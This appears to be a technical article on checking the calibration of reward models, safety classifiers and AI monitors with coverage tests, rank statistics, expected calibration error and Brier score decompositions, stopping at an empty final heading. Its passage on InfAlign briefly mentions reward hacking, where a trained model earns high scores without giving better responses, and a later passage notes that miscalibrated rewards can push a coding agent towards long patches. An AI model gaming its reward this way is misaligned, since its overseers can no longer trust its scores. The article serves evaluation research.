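# Coverage Tests and Rank Statistics for Checking the Calibration of Reward Models and Monitors

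## Reward models, monitors and the uncertainty they report

Coverage tests and rank statistics check whether a model is calibrated, meaning that its stated uncertainty matches observed frequency. Of the events to which a calibrated model gives a 70% probability, about 70% happen. Statisticians developed these checks for scientific simulations, where a method might report that an unknown quantity lies in a certain range with 90% probability, and a researcher wants to know whether such ranges contain the quantity 90% of the time. AI developers now use models that report similar numbers about text, code and the actions of other AI systems.

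Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017, rates comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. A sample comment in Google's developer tutorial, *Get started with Perspective API*, receives 0.9. According to notes from Perspective's documentation, which ModsysML reproduces for users of its moderation console, this score means that 9 out of 10 people would consider the comment toxic. A site with few moderators might therefore publish everything below 0.9 and hold the rest for review. Researchers have repeated the documentation's interpretation; *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), for example, explains a score of 0.7 as 7 in 10 people finding the comment toxic. The interpretation is plausible because 3 to 10 raters tagged each comment in the training data, and the label was the share of them who tagged it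 as toxic.

But that reading is wrong, according to *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 241 papers that use or study the service. It finds that the score does not match the prevalence of toxicity, its severity, or the agreement among annotators. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real forum. Suppose that 0.9 is exactly right for such a dataset, so that the odds of toxicity are 9 to 1. On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, and where toxic and harmless comments otherwise look the way they did in the dataset, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of even. The odds for this comment then drop to 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%, so the moderator is holding back a comment that is probably harmless. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as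 the service's last day, but the problem will remain because newer systems produce scores of the same form.

### The systems and the decisions that depend on them

A reward model scores responses to a prompt. Developers usually train it on human comparisons, in which a rater sees two responses and picks the better one, and then use it to train a language model: the training run adjusts the language model so that its responses earn higher rewards. The usual link between rewards and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

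P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

If response A has a reward of 3.1 and response B has a reward of 1.7, the reward margin (the difference between them) is 1.4, and the formula gives an 80% chance that a rater prefers A. Adding 10 to both rewards does not change this probability, so a reward of 3.1 has no meaning on its own.

No human checks most of the scores used in a training run, and errors in them directly affect the trained model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives an example with a related kind of reward, a judge model's probability that an answer is correct. On hard problems, the judge still ranked answers well, giving a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 89% of the time. But its average probability was 0.28, while only 17% of the answers were correct.

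A process reward model scores each step of a solution, typically in mathematics. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) treats a score as the probability that the step is correct, and notes that other papers treat it as the probability that the partial solution will end in a correct answer. These probabilities can differ greatly, because a correct first step on a very hard problem may still leave little chance of a correct answer. The chance of ending correctly also depends on which language model writes the remaining steps, and the process reward model does not receive that information.

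These scores are commonly used in best-of-n selection, where a program samples n solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that any transformation that preserves the ranking leaves the selection unchanged, however badly it distorts the probabilities. But the probabilities matter if the program also decides how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) attempts, rounded up, give a chance of at least C that one of them is correct. For a target of 95% and a reported p of 0.5, the program makes 5 attempts. If the true p is 0.2, those 5 attempts include a correct answer only 67% of the time, and the program would have needed 14 to reach the target.

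Safety classifiers, also called guard models, label a prompt or a response as harmful or not. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes most current ones as language models that read the conversation and produce a single verdict word such as "safe" or "unsafe". *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) points out that this verdict comes without a probability. Anyone who wants one has to recover it from the weight that the model puts on the possible label words. Lek and colleagues built a guard that instead measures how well the text fits each label, then turns the difference into a probability of harm. The conversion assumes that the two labels are equally common, the same assumption that caused trouble with Perspective.

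A monitor watches an AI's inputs, outputs or actions and scores how suspicious they are. OpenAI's moderation service is a simple system of a similar kind. It can score what a user sends to a model and what the model writes back, including the arguments the model passes to outside tools. OpenAI describes each score as the moderation model's "confidence" that the content belongs to a category of harm. It recommends using the scores for logging, routing and human-review queues, and advises against using them to block content automatically. It also warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration, because it keeps upgrading the underlying model. A reviewer who can read only 100 conversations a day needs to know roughly how many of the flagged ones are harmful, and cannot work that out from a good ranking alone.

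### Three claims under one name

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) states that scalar reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry likelihood "provide no uncertainty" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method described above). In the example, the model gives an 80% probability that a rater picks A, but it doesn't indicate how far off its margin of 1.4 might be. One can check probabilities like the 80% by collecting ratings and seeing how often events of this kind happen. Expected calibration error, the most common measure of calibration, does roughly that.

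That would be a claim about a hidden quantity, given as an interval or a whole distribution. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods from ETH Zurich, works with reward models that output a lower and an upper bound for each reward. If the bounds are 0.5 on either side of each of the two rewards above, the margin runs from 0.4 to 2.4, and the probability that a rater prefers A runs from 60% to 92%. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a process reward model to output a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, over the chance that a partial solution will succeed. Two partial solutions can then have the same mean of 0.7 but standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.05, whereas an ordinary process reward model would output 0.7 for both.

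The remaining claim concerns the reward model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A Bayesian treatment replaces the single trained setting with a probability distribution over all settings, and gives higher probability to those that fit the comparisons better. One method in RewardUQ does this for the last layer only. That layer multiplies an embedding z (the list of numbers by which the language model represents a prompt and response) by a list of weights. The method gives the weights a Gaussian distribution, and the standard deviation of the reward is then √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H measures how tightly the comparisons constrain the weights in each direction. A response unlike anything in the comparisons gets a wide interval. Ensembles approximate the distribution more crudely, by training several copies of a model from different starting points and taking the spread of their rewards.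 A distribution over parameters always implies a distribution over rewards, but a model can also learn to output bounds on the reward directly, without any distribution over parameters.

The width of an interval can change what a training run rewards. Hahami and colleagues derive a cautious reward for Gaussian uncertainty, the mean minus σ²/(2β), where σ is the standard deviation and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. With β = 0.5, the full variance is subtracted. A response with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 1.0 then scores 1.0, below a safer response with mean 1.7 and standard deviation 0.2, which scores 1.66. If the reward model understates the first standard deviation by half, the riskier response scores 1.75 and wins. Some evaluations cannot detect this kind of error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026),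 which trains a reward model to predict quantiles, measures prediction error on the half of the test samples with the lowest estimated uncertainty. This rewards a method for ranking the samples correctly by uncertainty, and the result would be the same if every interval were half as wide.

### Noise in the labels and ignorance from limited data

A reward model can report 50% for two different reasons. People may be evenly split on the two responses, so that another thousand ratings would still come out even. Or the training data may contain so few relevant examples that some plausible parameter settings give 90% and others 10%. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic, and the variance of a rater's choice is the sum of the two. That variance is 0.25 in both cases. When raters are evenly split, all of it is aleatoric. When half the plausible settings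 give 90% and half give 10%, 0.16 is epistemic and 0.09 is aleatoric, and more data would remove only the 0.16.

Researchers disagree about whether a response's reward is itself random. RewardUQ follows the more common assumption that each response has one fixed reward and that chance enters only when a rater chooses, so any spread in a reward reflects a lack of knowledge about it. Other work adds random noise to the reward. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, describes methods of both kinds. In some, the variance of the predicted reward represents ambiguity in the human data, while in others a distribution over the model's weights represents what the model has not learned. Two reward models might both report 2.0 ± 0.5, but the intervals could represent different kinds of uncertainty, and a tester who confuses them will check the interval against the wrong quantity.

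Label noise is more manageable in process reward models. Li and colleagues use a dataset in which a language model completed each partial solution 16 times, and the label records how many completions reached the right answer. If the true chance of success is one half, the count has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2, so 6 and 10 are both unremarkable. Standard training nevertheless treats 6/16 as the true chance. Sampling more completions would reduce this noise, whereas adding more raters would not remove disagreement among the public.

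### Why simulation-based inference needed its own tests

Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, introduce the field with the example of a thrown ball. A simulator is a program that takes in parameters and generates data. Here it takes the angle of the throw and returns the distance, with some randomness from wind and measurement error. The task is to infer the angle from the distance. The prior is the probability distribution over angles before anyone measures the distance, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. For a distance of 13 metres, the posterior has two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both land there. A 90% credible interval is a range of angles with 90% probability under the posterior. When the posterior has two peaks, a credible region may consist of two separate ranges.

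Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood, the probability of the observed data under each possible parameter value, to give the posterior. For many scientific simulators nobody can compute the likelihood, because the program may contain thousands of hidden random variables and the calculation would have to account for every combination of them. But running the program forwards is easy. Simulation-based inference draws parameters from the prior, runs the simulator on each (1,000 times for the ball) and trains a neural network on the resulting pairs of parameters and outputs. The network then returns an approximate posterior for any new distance.

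The network's posterior may be a poor approximation. The researcher can't compare it with the exact posterior, because the network was needed precisely where the exact posterior was unavailable. But the researcher knows the true angle for every simulated throw, and can simulate thousands of throws and count how often the network's 90% regions contain it. This is a test of expected coverage. The researcher can also draw samples from each reported posterior and record how many fall below the true angle. Over many throws, these ranks should be spread evenly, and testing whether they are is called simulation-based calibration.

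*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses ranks, but it uses "calibrated" in a different sense that has nothing to do with truth. A response's calibrated reward is the share of a reference model's responses to the same prompt that it outscores, with ties counting half. A response that beats 83 out of 100 and ties with 4 has a calibrated reward of 0.85. This puts rewards for different prompts on a common scale, and in the paper's experiments it helped against reward hacking, where a trained model earns high scores without giving better responses. But leaving ties aside, the calibrated rewards of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for any reward model, so even one that scored responses at random would pass a test for uniform ranks.

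In simulation-based calibration, an even spread of ranks is informative because the true value comes from outside the model being tested. In the ball example, the simulator's user chose the angle. The true quality of a chatbot's answer is neither chosen nor drawn from a known prior, and human ratings measure it with noise. Can tests that rely on knowing the true value still be used to audit reward models, safety classifiers and monitors?

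## Choosing the truth to test against

A tester who has no true reward can use one of four substitutes: one person's label, several people's labels on the same item, repeated attempts to finish a partial solution, or a simulation in which the tester sets the truth. They differ in cost and in what the tester can conclude from them.

### Margins have true values, but single rewards do not

To test a Bradley-Terry reward model, the tester first has to find a quantity that has a true value. The reward of a single response has no true value, because adding a constant to every reward changes no prediction. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. A coverage test therefore can't check an interval such as 3.1 ± 0.5 for one reward.

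Ignoring this can badly distort an ensemble's intervals. Suppose three copies of a reward model give responses A and B the rewards 3.1 and 1.7, 8.1 and 6.7, and −1.9 and −3.3. Every copy has a margin of 1.4 and gives an 80% chance that a rater prefers A, but each response's reward has a standard deviation of 5 across the copies. *RewardUQ* sets the bounds of one of its ensembles two standard deviations either side of the mean. Bounds that wide on each reward would let the margin run from −18.6 to 21.4, and the preference probability from almost 0 to almost 100%, although the copies agree exactly on the margin. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a term to the training loss that pulls rewards towards zero, and it says practitioners often overlook this step.

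It is simpler to compute the margin within each copy and then measure its spread. For a reward model with a Bayesian last layer, the equivalent is √((z_A − z_B)ᵀH⁻¹(z_A − z_B)), which uses the difference between the two embeddings. Both rewards depend on the same uncertain weights, so most of the error cancels when the responses are similar. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, instead add the variances of the two rewards. They treat the responses as independent because different language models wrote them, but the errors in both rewards come from the same estimated weights. In one of their examples, the rewards are 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the difference runs from −1.138 to 1.183. Such an interval is too wide if the two responses have similar embeddings.

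Under the Bradley-Terry model, the true margin is the log odds that a rater prefers A. If 80% of raters would choose A, the margin is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The tester can compare this margin with human labels.

### Labels from people

Single labels are the easiest truth to obtain, since most preference datasets already contain them. They are enough for an ordinary calibration check, but they don't show whether a probability is right for any particular pair. Suppose the model reports a 70% probability that a rater prefers A for each of 1,000 pairs, and raters choose A in 700. The public might be split 70 to 30 on every pair, or it might be unanimous on every pair, in favour of A on 700 and B on 300. The model passes either way, although in the unanimous case each of its probabilities is wrong by at least 30 percentage points.

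A single label may also record something different from what the reward model was trained to predict. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests the calibration of Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where each prompt has four responses, one of them marked correct. If raters choose the correct response 80% of the time, a reward model that assigns it a probability of 80% matches the raters exactly, but it will look underconfident on a benchmark where that response is always the right one.

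Collecting several labels on each pair would distinguish the split public from the unanimous one. With ten raters per pair, the number choosing A would cluster around 7 if the public were split, and would always be 0 or 10 if it were unanimous. The tester should keep these counts rather than reduce them to a majority verdict, because when 7 of 10 raters choose A, a model that reports 99% scores better against the majority verdict than one that reports 70%. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains and scores its rewards against the observed fraction of raters who prefer each response.

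Collecting enough human ratings for each item is expensive. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, wanted to train language models to predict how a population of raters would split, but found that most datasets had too few raters per item. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash instead, giving it a randomly chosen persona for each vote, and collected 10 votes on each of 1,000 test prompts. Agreement with these votes shows that a model can predict how Gemini's simulated raters split, but real people might split differently.

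Ten raters may also be too few. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimates how many raters per item give the most reliable statistical tests. Once the analysis accounted for how each rater behaves across items, the best number rose from 40 to 100 for DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for conversations, and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset. If one strict rater labels hundreds of items, their strictness affects all of them, and adding items does not average it out.

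### Completions scored by a checker

For a process reward model, the tester can have a language model finish the same partial solution several times and use a checker to count the correct answers. Park and colleagues, for example, ran 8 completions from each partial solution. This uses computing time instead of raters' time, but a test with 500 questions, 8 solutions per question and 10 steps per solution has 40,000 partial solutions and, at 8 completions each, requires 320,000 completions.

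The chance of success depends on which language model finishes the solution and on its sampling settings, so a tester who changes either has to run the completions again. A checker that compares only final answers accepts right answers reached by faulty reasoning, so a tester can use it to evaluate a claimed chance of finishing correctly, but not a claim that a particular step is valid.

### Predicting the count

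Estimates of the true success rate are noisy, and a test that ignores this noise will count it as model error. With 8 completions of a partial solution and a true success rate of 0.5, the observed share of successes has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/8), or about 0.18. Suppose a process reward model's interval for the rate is 0.45 to 0.55, which is correct. The only possible observed share in that range is 4 out of 8, which occurs 27% of the time. A tester who treats the observed share as the truth will therefore record a miss in 73% of such cases and wrongly conclude that the model is overconfident. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take 625 completions per partial solution.

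Human votes have the same problem. The best judge model in *Judging with Confidence* had a mean squared error of 0.0764 against the shares of 10 votes, but even a judge that knew the true split of every pair could have an error of up to 0.025. Converting votes to margins makes the problem worse, because if all ten raters choose A, the estimated log odds are infinite.

The tester can fix this by turning the model's claim into a prediction of the count, which the tester observes exactly. The tester draws a success rate from the model's reported distribution, simulates 8 completions at that rate and records how many succeed. Repeating this thousands of times gives a predicted distribution for the count, which combines the model's uncertainty about the rate with the random variation in the completions. For the model that reports a rate between 0.45 and 0.55, about 93% of the predicted counts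 fall between 2 and 6. If the model is calibrated, about 93% of the observed counts should also fall in that range over many such partial solutions.

A formula shows how much a count can reveal. If the reported distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the predicted count out of n has variance

nμ(1 − μ) + n(n − 1)σ²

The two distributions in the earlier example both have a mean of 0.7, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.05. With 8 completions, the predicted counts have standard deviations of 1.67 and 1.35, so a tester needs many partial solutions to tell a calibrated distribution from one that is far too narrow. With 64 completions, the standard deviations are 9.6 and 4.8. With a single label, n is 1 and the term containing σ vanishes, so single labels can test a reported probability but not the width of the distribution around it.

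*RewardUQ* has only one label per pair, so it groups pairs with similar bounds and compares the average bound with the frequency of the label in each group. This can catch a lower bound that is too high on average. But if the central predictions are calibrated within those groups, even upper and lower bounds that nearly coincide will pass.

### Simulated truth

In a simulation, the tester knows the true margin because they chose the reward function. Liu, Lu and Sun used a toy problem in which the prompt and both responses are random numbers. Their reward function has three parameters, fixed at 1/4, 1/2 and 1/3. They generated simulated raters' choices from it, fitted a model to 200, 400 or 600 comparisons, and checked whether the model's 95% intervals contained the true reward. Single rewards have true values here because the formula doesn't allow an added constant. Over many repetitions,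 the intervals contained the true reward between 91.7% and 95.3% of the time.

The paper describes these rates as close to 95%, which is fair for 600 comparisons. With 400, however, coverage was about 92% for all four rewards checked. The reported standard errors are at most half a percentage point, so the shortfall is real. The shortfall could be larger in a language model. The paper's own reward model for text has 2,048 reward parameters and about 16 training comparisons for each parameter it estimates, whereas the simulated toy problem had at least 40.

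A more realistic simulation replaces the toy function with a "gold" reward model, usually a larger or stronger one. The gold model scores real responses, and the tester uses the margins between scores to generate preference labels. The tester then trains the reward model under test on those labels and checks whether its intervals contain the gold margins. This method uses real text, and the labels cost almost nothing. But the test can only show that the model under test recovers the gold model's preferences. If the gold model overrates long answers, a reward model that learns to do the same will pass.

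The gold model's probabilities also need checking. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) takes the "true" preference probabilities for its experiments from open reward models, but first corrects them for possible overconfidence using the observed frequencies in half of each dataset. Without this correction, the simulated raters would agree with one another more than real raters do, and their preferences would be unusually easy for the reward model under test to predict.

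Researchers also use gold models to compare ways of choosing answers. Liu, Lu and Sun trained their reward model for text on human ratings, used it to pick the best of several answers, and had another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B, score the picks. Choosing by the lower end of the interval beat choosing by the reward in 17 of 20 comparisons. This suggests that the intervals carry useful information, but it doesn't establish that a 95% interval contains the truth 95% of the time.

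### Testing a trained model or its fitting procedure

A tester can take a finished model, collect fresh cases with a usable truth, and compare each reported distribution with the outcome, without refitting anything. This checks whether the model's statements of uncertainty are right, on average, for cases like these, which is what someone about to deploy it needs to know. An outsider with no access to the training data can run the same test. Deistler and colleagues recommend networks that can return a posterior for any new case without retraining, partly because such tests then take little compute. A process reward model that outputs a distribution has the same advantage.

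The alternative is to test the fitting procedure. The tester draws a new set of true parameters each time, simulates a whole dataset of labels, and refits the reward model from scratch. For the Bayesian last layer, the tester keeps the real prompts, responses and embeddings, draws the layer's weights from the prior, computes the margin for each pair, and samples each label using the Bradley-Terry probability. The refitted posterior should be consistent with the weights that generated the labels. This test answers the narrower question of whether the procedure would report the right amount of uncertainty if the model's assumptions were true.

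Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, explain why the truth has to be drawn from the prior, not fixed at one convenient value. Suppose an unknown number has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a measurement adds normal noise with the same standard deviation. The correct 90% credible interval contains the truth 98% of the time if the tester always sets it to 0, but only 63% of the time if the tester always sets it to 2. The interval contains the truth 90% of the time only on average over truths drawn from the prior. Liu, Lu and Sun could use a fixed truth because they tested confidence intervals, which should reach the stated rate whatever the truth is. Their result still applies only to the one reward function they tried.

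Refitting can expose errors that are hard to see in a finished model. In the matrix H, which determines the width of the intervals, each comparison should carry a weight that depends on its predicted margin. *RewardUQ* leaves these weights out to save computation. The weights are never larger than 0.25, so omitting them treats each comparison as at least four times as informative as it is. Where the data outweigh the prior, the reported standard deviation is then at most half of what it should be, which a refitting test would show directly.

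The drawback is the number of training runs. Refitting a last layer 400 times is feasible because the language model's embeddings stay the same. RewardUQ also tests an ensemble of 8 adapters, small sets of extra weights trained inside the language model, and refitting that ensemble 400 times would take 3,200 training runs. Talts and colleagues also stress that passing the test is evidence only about the computation. It doesn't show that real raters, who may disagree systematically, follow the Bradley-Terry formula.

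Full simulation-based calibration uses this refitting design, but no one appears to have published an example for a language-model reward model. Liu, Lu and Sun's toy simulation comes closest. The table matches common claims with a truth to test against and a test to use.

| Claim made | Usable truth | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| A rater will prefer A with probability 80% | Single labels on many pairs | Compare reported probabilities with observed frequencies |
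| Between 60% and 92% of raters prefer A | Several labels on each pair | Predict the number of votes for A and compare it with the count |
| This partial solution's chance of success follows a stated distribution | Repeated completions by a named language model, scored by a checker | Predict the number of correct answers and compare it with the count |
| The margin lies between 0.4 and 2.4 with 90% probability | Margins from a known reward function or a gold model that generated the training labels | Count how often the intervals contain the true margin |
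| The parameters follow a stated posterior | Parameters drawn from the prior, with simulated labels | Refit on each simulated dataset and check the ranks of the true values |
| The reward of A is 3.1 ± 0.5 (Bradley-Terry) | None | Restate the claim as a margin |

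## Testing single probabilities

Most safety classifiers report a single probability for a yes-or-no event, such as a 70% chance that a prompt is harmful. Ordinary labels are enough to test these probabilities, usually with a reliability diagram and a number that summarises it, the expected calibration error (ECE).

### Reliability diagrams and ECE

To draw a reliability diagram, the tester sorts the test cases into bins by reported probability. Each bin becomes one point, with the average reported probability on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful cases on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean that the model overstates the risk. Some diagrams put each point at the centre of its bin instead. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) shows that this can move a point by up to half the bin's width, enough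 to make a calibrated model look miscalibrated.

ECE is the average vertical distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |y_b − p_b|

Here N is the total number of cases, n_b is the number in bin b, p_b is their average reported probability, and y_b is the share that are harmful. One of the survey's examples has 30 cases in five bins. In one bin, seven cases have reported probabilities of 0.7 or 0.8, but the event happened in only two of them, a gap of 48 percentage points. The gaps in the other bins range from 5 to 24 points, and the ECE is 0.187.

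Some benchmarks use the model's confidence in its verdict instead of the probability of harm, so a 20% probability of harm counts as 80% confidence in "safe". This can hide errors. Suppose a guard gives 0.2 to a group of prompts of which 10% are harmful, and 0.8 to an equally large group of which 70% are harmful. It overstates the risk by 10 points in both groups. But its confidence is 80% in both groups, and its verdicts are right 90% of the time in the first and 70% in the second. That averages to 80%, so the ECE computed from confidence is zero.

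*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models used as content moderators, reports ECEs of this kind from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. It also reports ECE separately by true label. Llama, which flags too much, has an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. These separate figures show which mistakes dominate, but they don't measure calibration. Suppose a perfectly calibrated guard gives each of 100 prompts a 0.7 probability of being harmful, and 70 of them are. Its "harmful" verdict is right for those 70 and wrong for the other 30, so its 70% confidence looks 30 points too low on the harmful prompts and 70 points too high on the benign ones.

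Lek and colleagues report that their own guard had an average ECE of 0.0875, the lowest in their comparison. They found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers but had less reliable confidence. They also count the errors a guard makes with more than 90% confidence, since these do the most damage in deployment.

### The part of ECE that comes from chance

Even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ECE on a finite test set. Suppose a perfectly calibrated guard reports probabilities close to 0.5 for 1,000 prompts, and the tester sorts them into ten bins of 100. Each bin should contain about 50 harmful prompts, but the count varies like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. The share of harmful prompts in a bin has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 0.05. ECE uses absolute values, so a bin with four harmful prompts too many doesn't cancel a bin with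 four too few. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. The expected ECE is therefore about 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%.

With 20 bins, the expected ECE would be 5.6%, and reducing it to 1% with ten bins would take 16,000 prompts. Chance adds much less when the model is miscalibrated. If every reported probability were 10 points too high, the expected ECE would be 10.1%, because noise would rarely change the sign of the gap between reported and observed rates in a bin. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found the same pattern in simulations based on image classifiers, with the largest bias for perfectly calibrated models. They recommend using bins with equal numbers of cases instead of bins of equal width.

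This makes it risky to compare the raw ECEs of two models. If the guard's probabilities were near 0.02 instead of 0.5, chance would contribute only about 1% with the same 1,000 prompts. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives a related result for a squared version of ECE, showing that among models that are right at least half the time, the bias shrinks as accuracy rises, so a more accurate model can look better calibrated when it isn't.

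Binning can also make ECE too low. Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of prompts scored 0.42 and 0.48, and the true frequencies are 48% and 42%. The average score and the average frequency are both 45%, so the bin has no gap, although each score is off by 6 points. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows that an unbiased estimator of calibration error is impossible even in the simplest setting. Its method fits a correction to the reported probabilities on part of the test data, then measures how much the correction helps on the rest. On average the result can't exceed the true calibration error, so a tester can report it beside the ordinary ECE as a cautious lower estimate.

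*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) proposed simulating labels from the model's own probabilities to test whether an observed ECE is larger than chance would produce. The tester keeps every reported probability and replaces the real labels with random ones, so that a prompt scored 0.7 is labeled "harmful" with probability 0.7. The model is perfectly calibrated for these labels by construction. The tester then computes the ECE with the same bins, repeats this about 1,000 times, and checks where the real ECE falls among the simulated ones.

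In the example with 1,000 prompts, about 95% of the simulated ECEs would be below 5.6%. An observed ECE of 4.5% would be unremarkable, and 7% would be strong evidence of miscalibration. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) gives the p-value as 1 − r/(m + 1), where m is the number of simulations and r is the number whose error is no larger than the observed one. The same simulations can also be used to draw a band around the diagonal of the reliability diagram, showing how far from the diagonal a calibrated model's points would typically fall.

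An ordinary bootstrap, which redraws the cases together with their real labels, can't replace the simulation because it estimates how much the ECE might vary between samples but doesn't correct its bias. However, the simulation treats the labels as independent, so it will reject calibrated models too often when one rater labelled many of the prompts.

### A calibrated classifier can be useless

If 20% of prompts are harmful, a guard that reports 0.2 for every prompt is perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. More generally, Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that grouping inputs by any feature and reporting the frequency of the event in each group produces a calibrated classifier. For example, a guard could group prompts only by whether they have an odd or even number of characters.

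The Brier score, the average squared difference between the reported probability and the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), penalises this kind of guard. It splits into two parts:

average of (p − y)² = average of (p − c)² + average of c(1 − c)

Here p is the reported probability, y is the label, and c is the true frequency of harm among all prompts with the same reported probability. The (p − c)² term is the calibration loss. The c(1 − c) term, which statisticians call the refinement loss, measures poor discrimination and is large when harmful and harmless prompts receive the same score.

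Unlike the constant guard, a second guard assigns a probability of 0.9 to 200 prompts, of which 140 are harmful, and 0.1 to 800 prompts, of which 60 are harmful.

| Guard | ECE | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 0.2 for every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Reports 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.0085 | 0.0975 | 0.106 |
| The same guard, corrected to 0.7 and 0.075 | 0 | 0 | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |

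The constant guard has a lower ECE than the uncorrected guard, even though the uncorrected guard is clearly more useful. Replacing each score with the frequency of harm at that score removes the calibration loss. Temperature scaling, a common correction with a single parameter, can't remove it here, because a temperature that moved 0.9 to 0.7 would also move 0.1 to 0.3. No correction that uses only the scores can reduce the refinement loss.

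A Brier score is hard to interpret alone because its scale depends on how common harm is. If 1% of prompts were harmful, a guard that always reported 0.01 would get a seemingly excellent score of 0.0099. Testers should therefore compare a guard's Brier score with that of such a constant guard on the same data. They also need more than one measure, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. In *Safety-Flag*, OLMo has the lowest ECE of the ranked models but misses the largest share of harmful items.

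### SWE-RM and calibration in training

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) studied whether calibration matters when a reward model is used to train a coding agent. Their reward model reads the full record of an agent's attempt to fix a software issue and predicts YES (fixed) or NO. The reward is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. They compared two reward models that were almost equally good at choosing the best of several attempts, raising the success rate by 4.7% and 4.5%. In reinforcement learning, however, one produced steady improvement, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed. The model that produced steady improvement was three times better calibrated by ECE. Its AUC, the probability that a random successful attempt outscores a random failure, was also 0.095 higher.

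Two reward models can rank attempts almost equally well but differ widely in calibration. On attempts by the agent Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the final model, SWE-RM, had an AUC of 0.783 and an ECE of 0.051, while an earlier reward model, the SWE-Gym verifier, had an AUC of 0.776 and an ECE of 0.223. The test used 32 attempts at each of 500 tasks. If all 16,000 attempts were independent, chance would add at most about 0.01 to the ECE, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If they always had the same score and result, there would be only 500 independent cases, and chance could add up to 0.056. That is too small to explain the gap between the two models, but chance could account for some of SWE-RM's 0.051.

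Shum and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that calibration error biases training. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each attempt moves the agent's parameters in the direction g that makes that attempt more likely. The reward r scales this move, so the average update is the average of r × g. The ideal update would use c × g, where c is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. They argue that if the reward model is calibrated, attempts with a reward of 0.7 succeed 70% of the time, so replacing c with r leaves the average update unchanged.

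A calibrated reward can still be useless for training. If an agent uses two strategies equally often, and they succeed 80% and 40% of the time, a constant reward of 0.6 is calibrated but doesn't favor the better strategy. The average update is zero because g averages to zero over the agent's own attempts. Calibration isn't always necessary either, since adding 0.2 to every reward would raise the ECE of a calibrated model to 0.2 without changing the average update.

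The argument can be repaired by splitting the error in the reward, much as the Brier score splits:

r − c = (r − s) + (s − c)

where s is the success rate among attempts with reward r. The r − s term is the calibration error, and it biases the update if it is larger for some kinds of attempt than for others. A reward model that overrates long patches, for example, will push the agent towards writing them. The s − c term remains even when calibration is perfect, and it biases the update if attempts with the same reward differ systematically in their chance of success.

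The training results are consistent with this but don't isolate the effect of calibration. An agent trained on SWE-RM's rewards alone scored 31.3% on Terminal Bench, a test of command-line tasks, while one trained with a poorly calibrated reward model scored 15.0%. But the poorly calibrated model was trained on 5,000 attempts, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM, and also had a lower AUC. A cleaner experiment would be to distort SWE-RM's scores without changing their order, then repeat the training.

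### The PIT for a yes-or-no event

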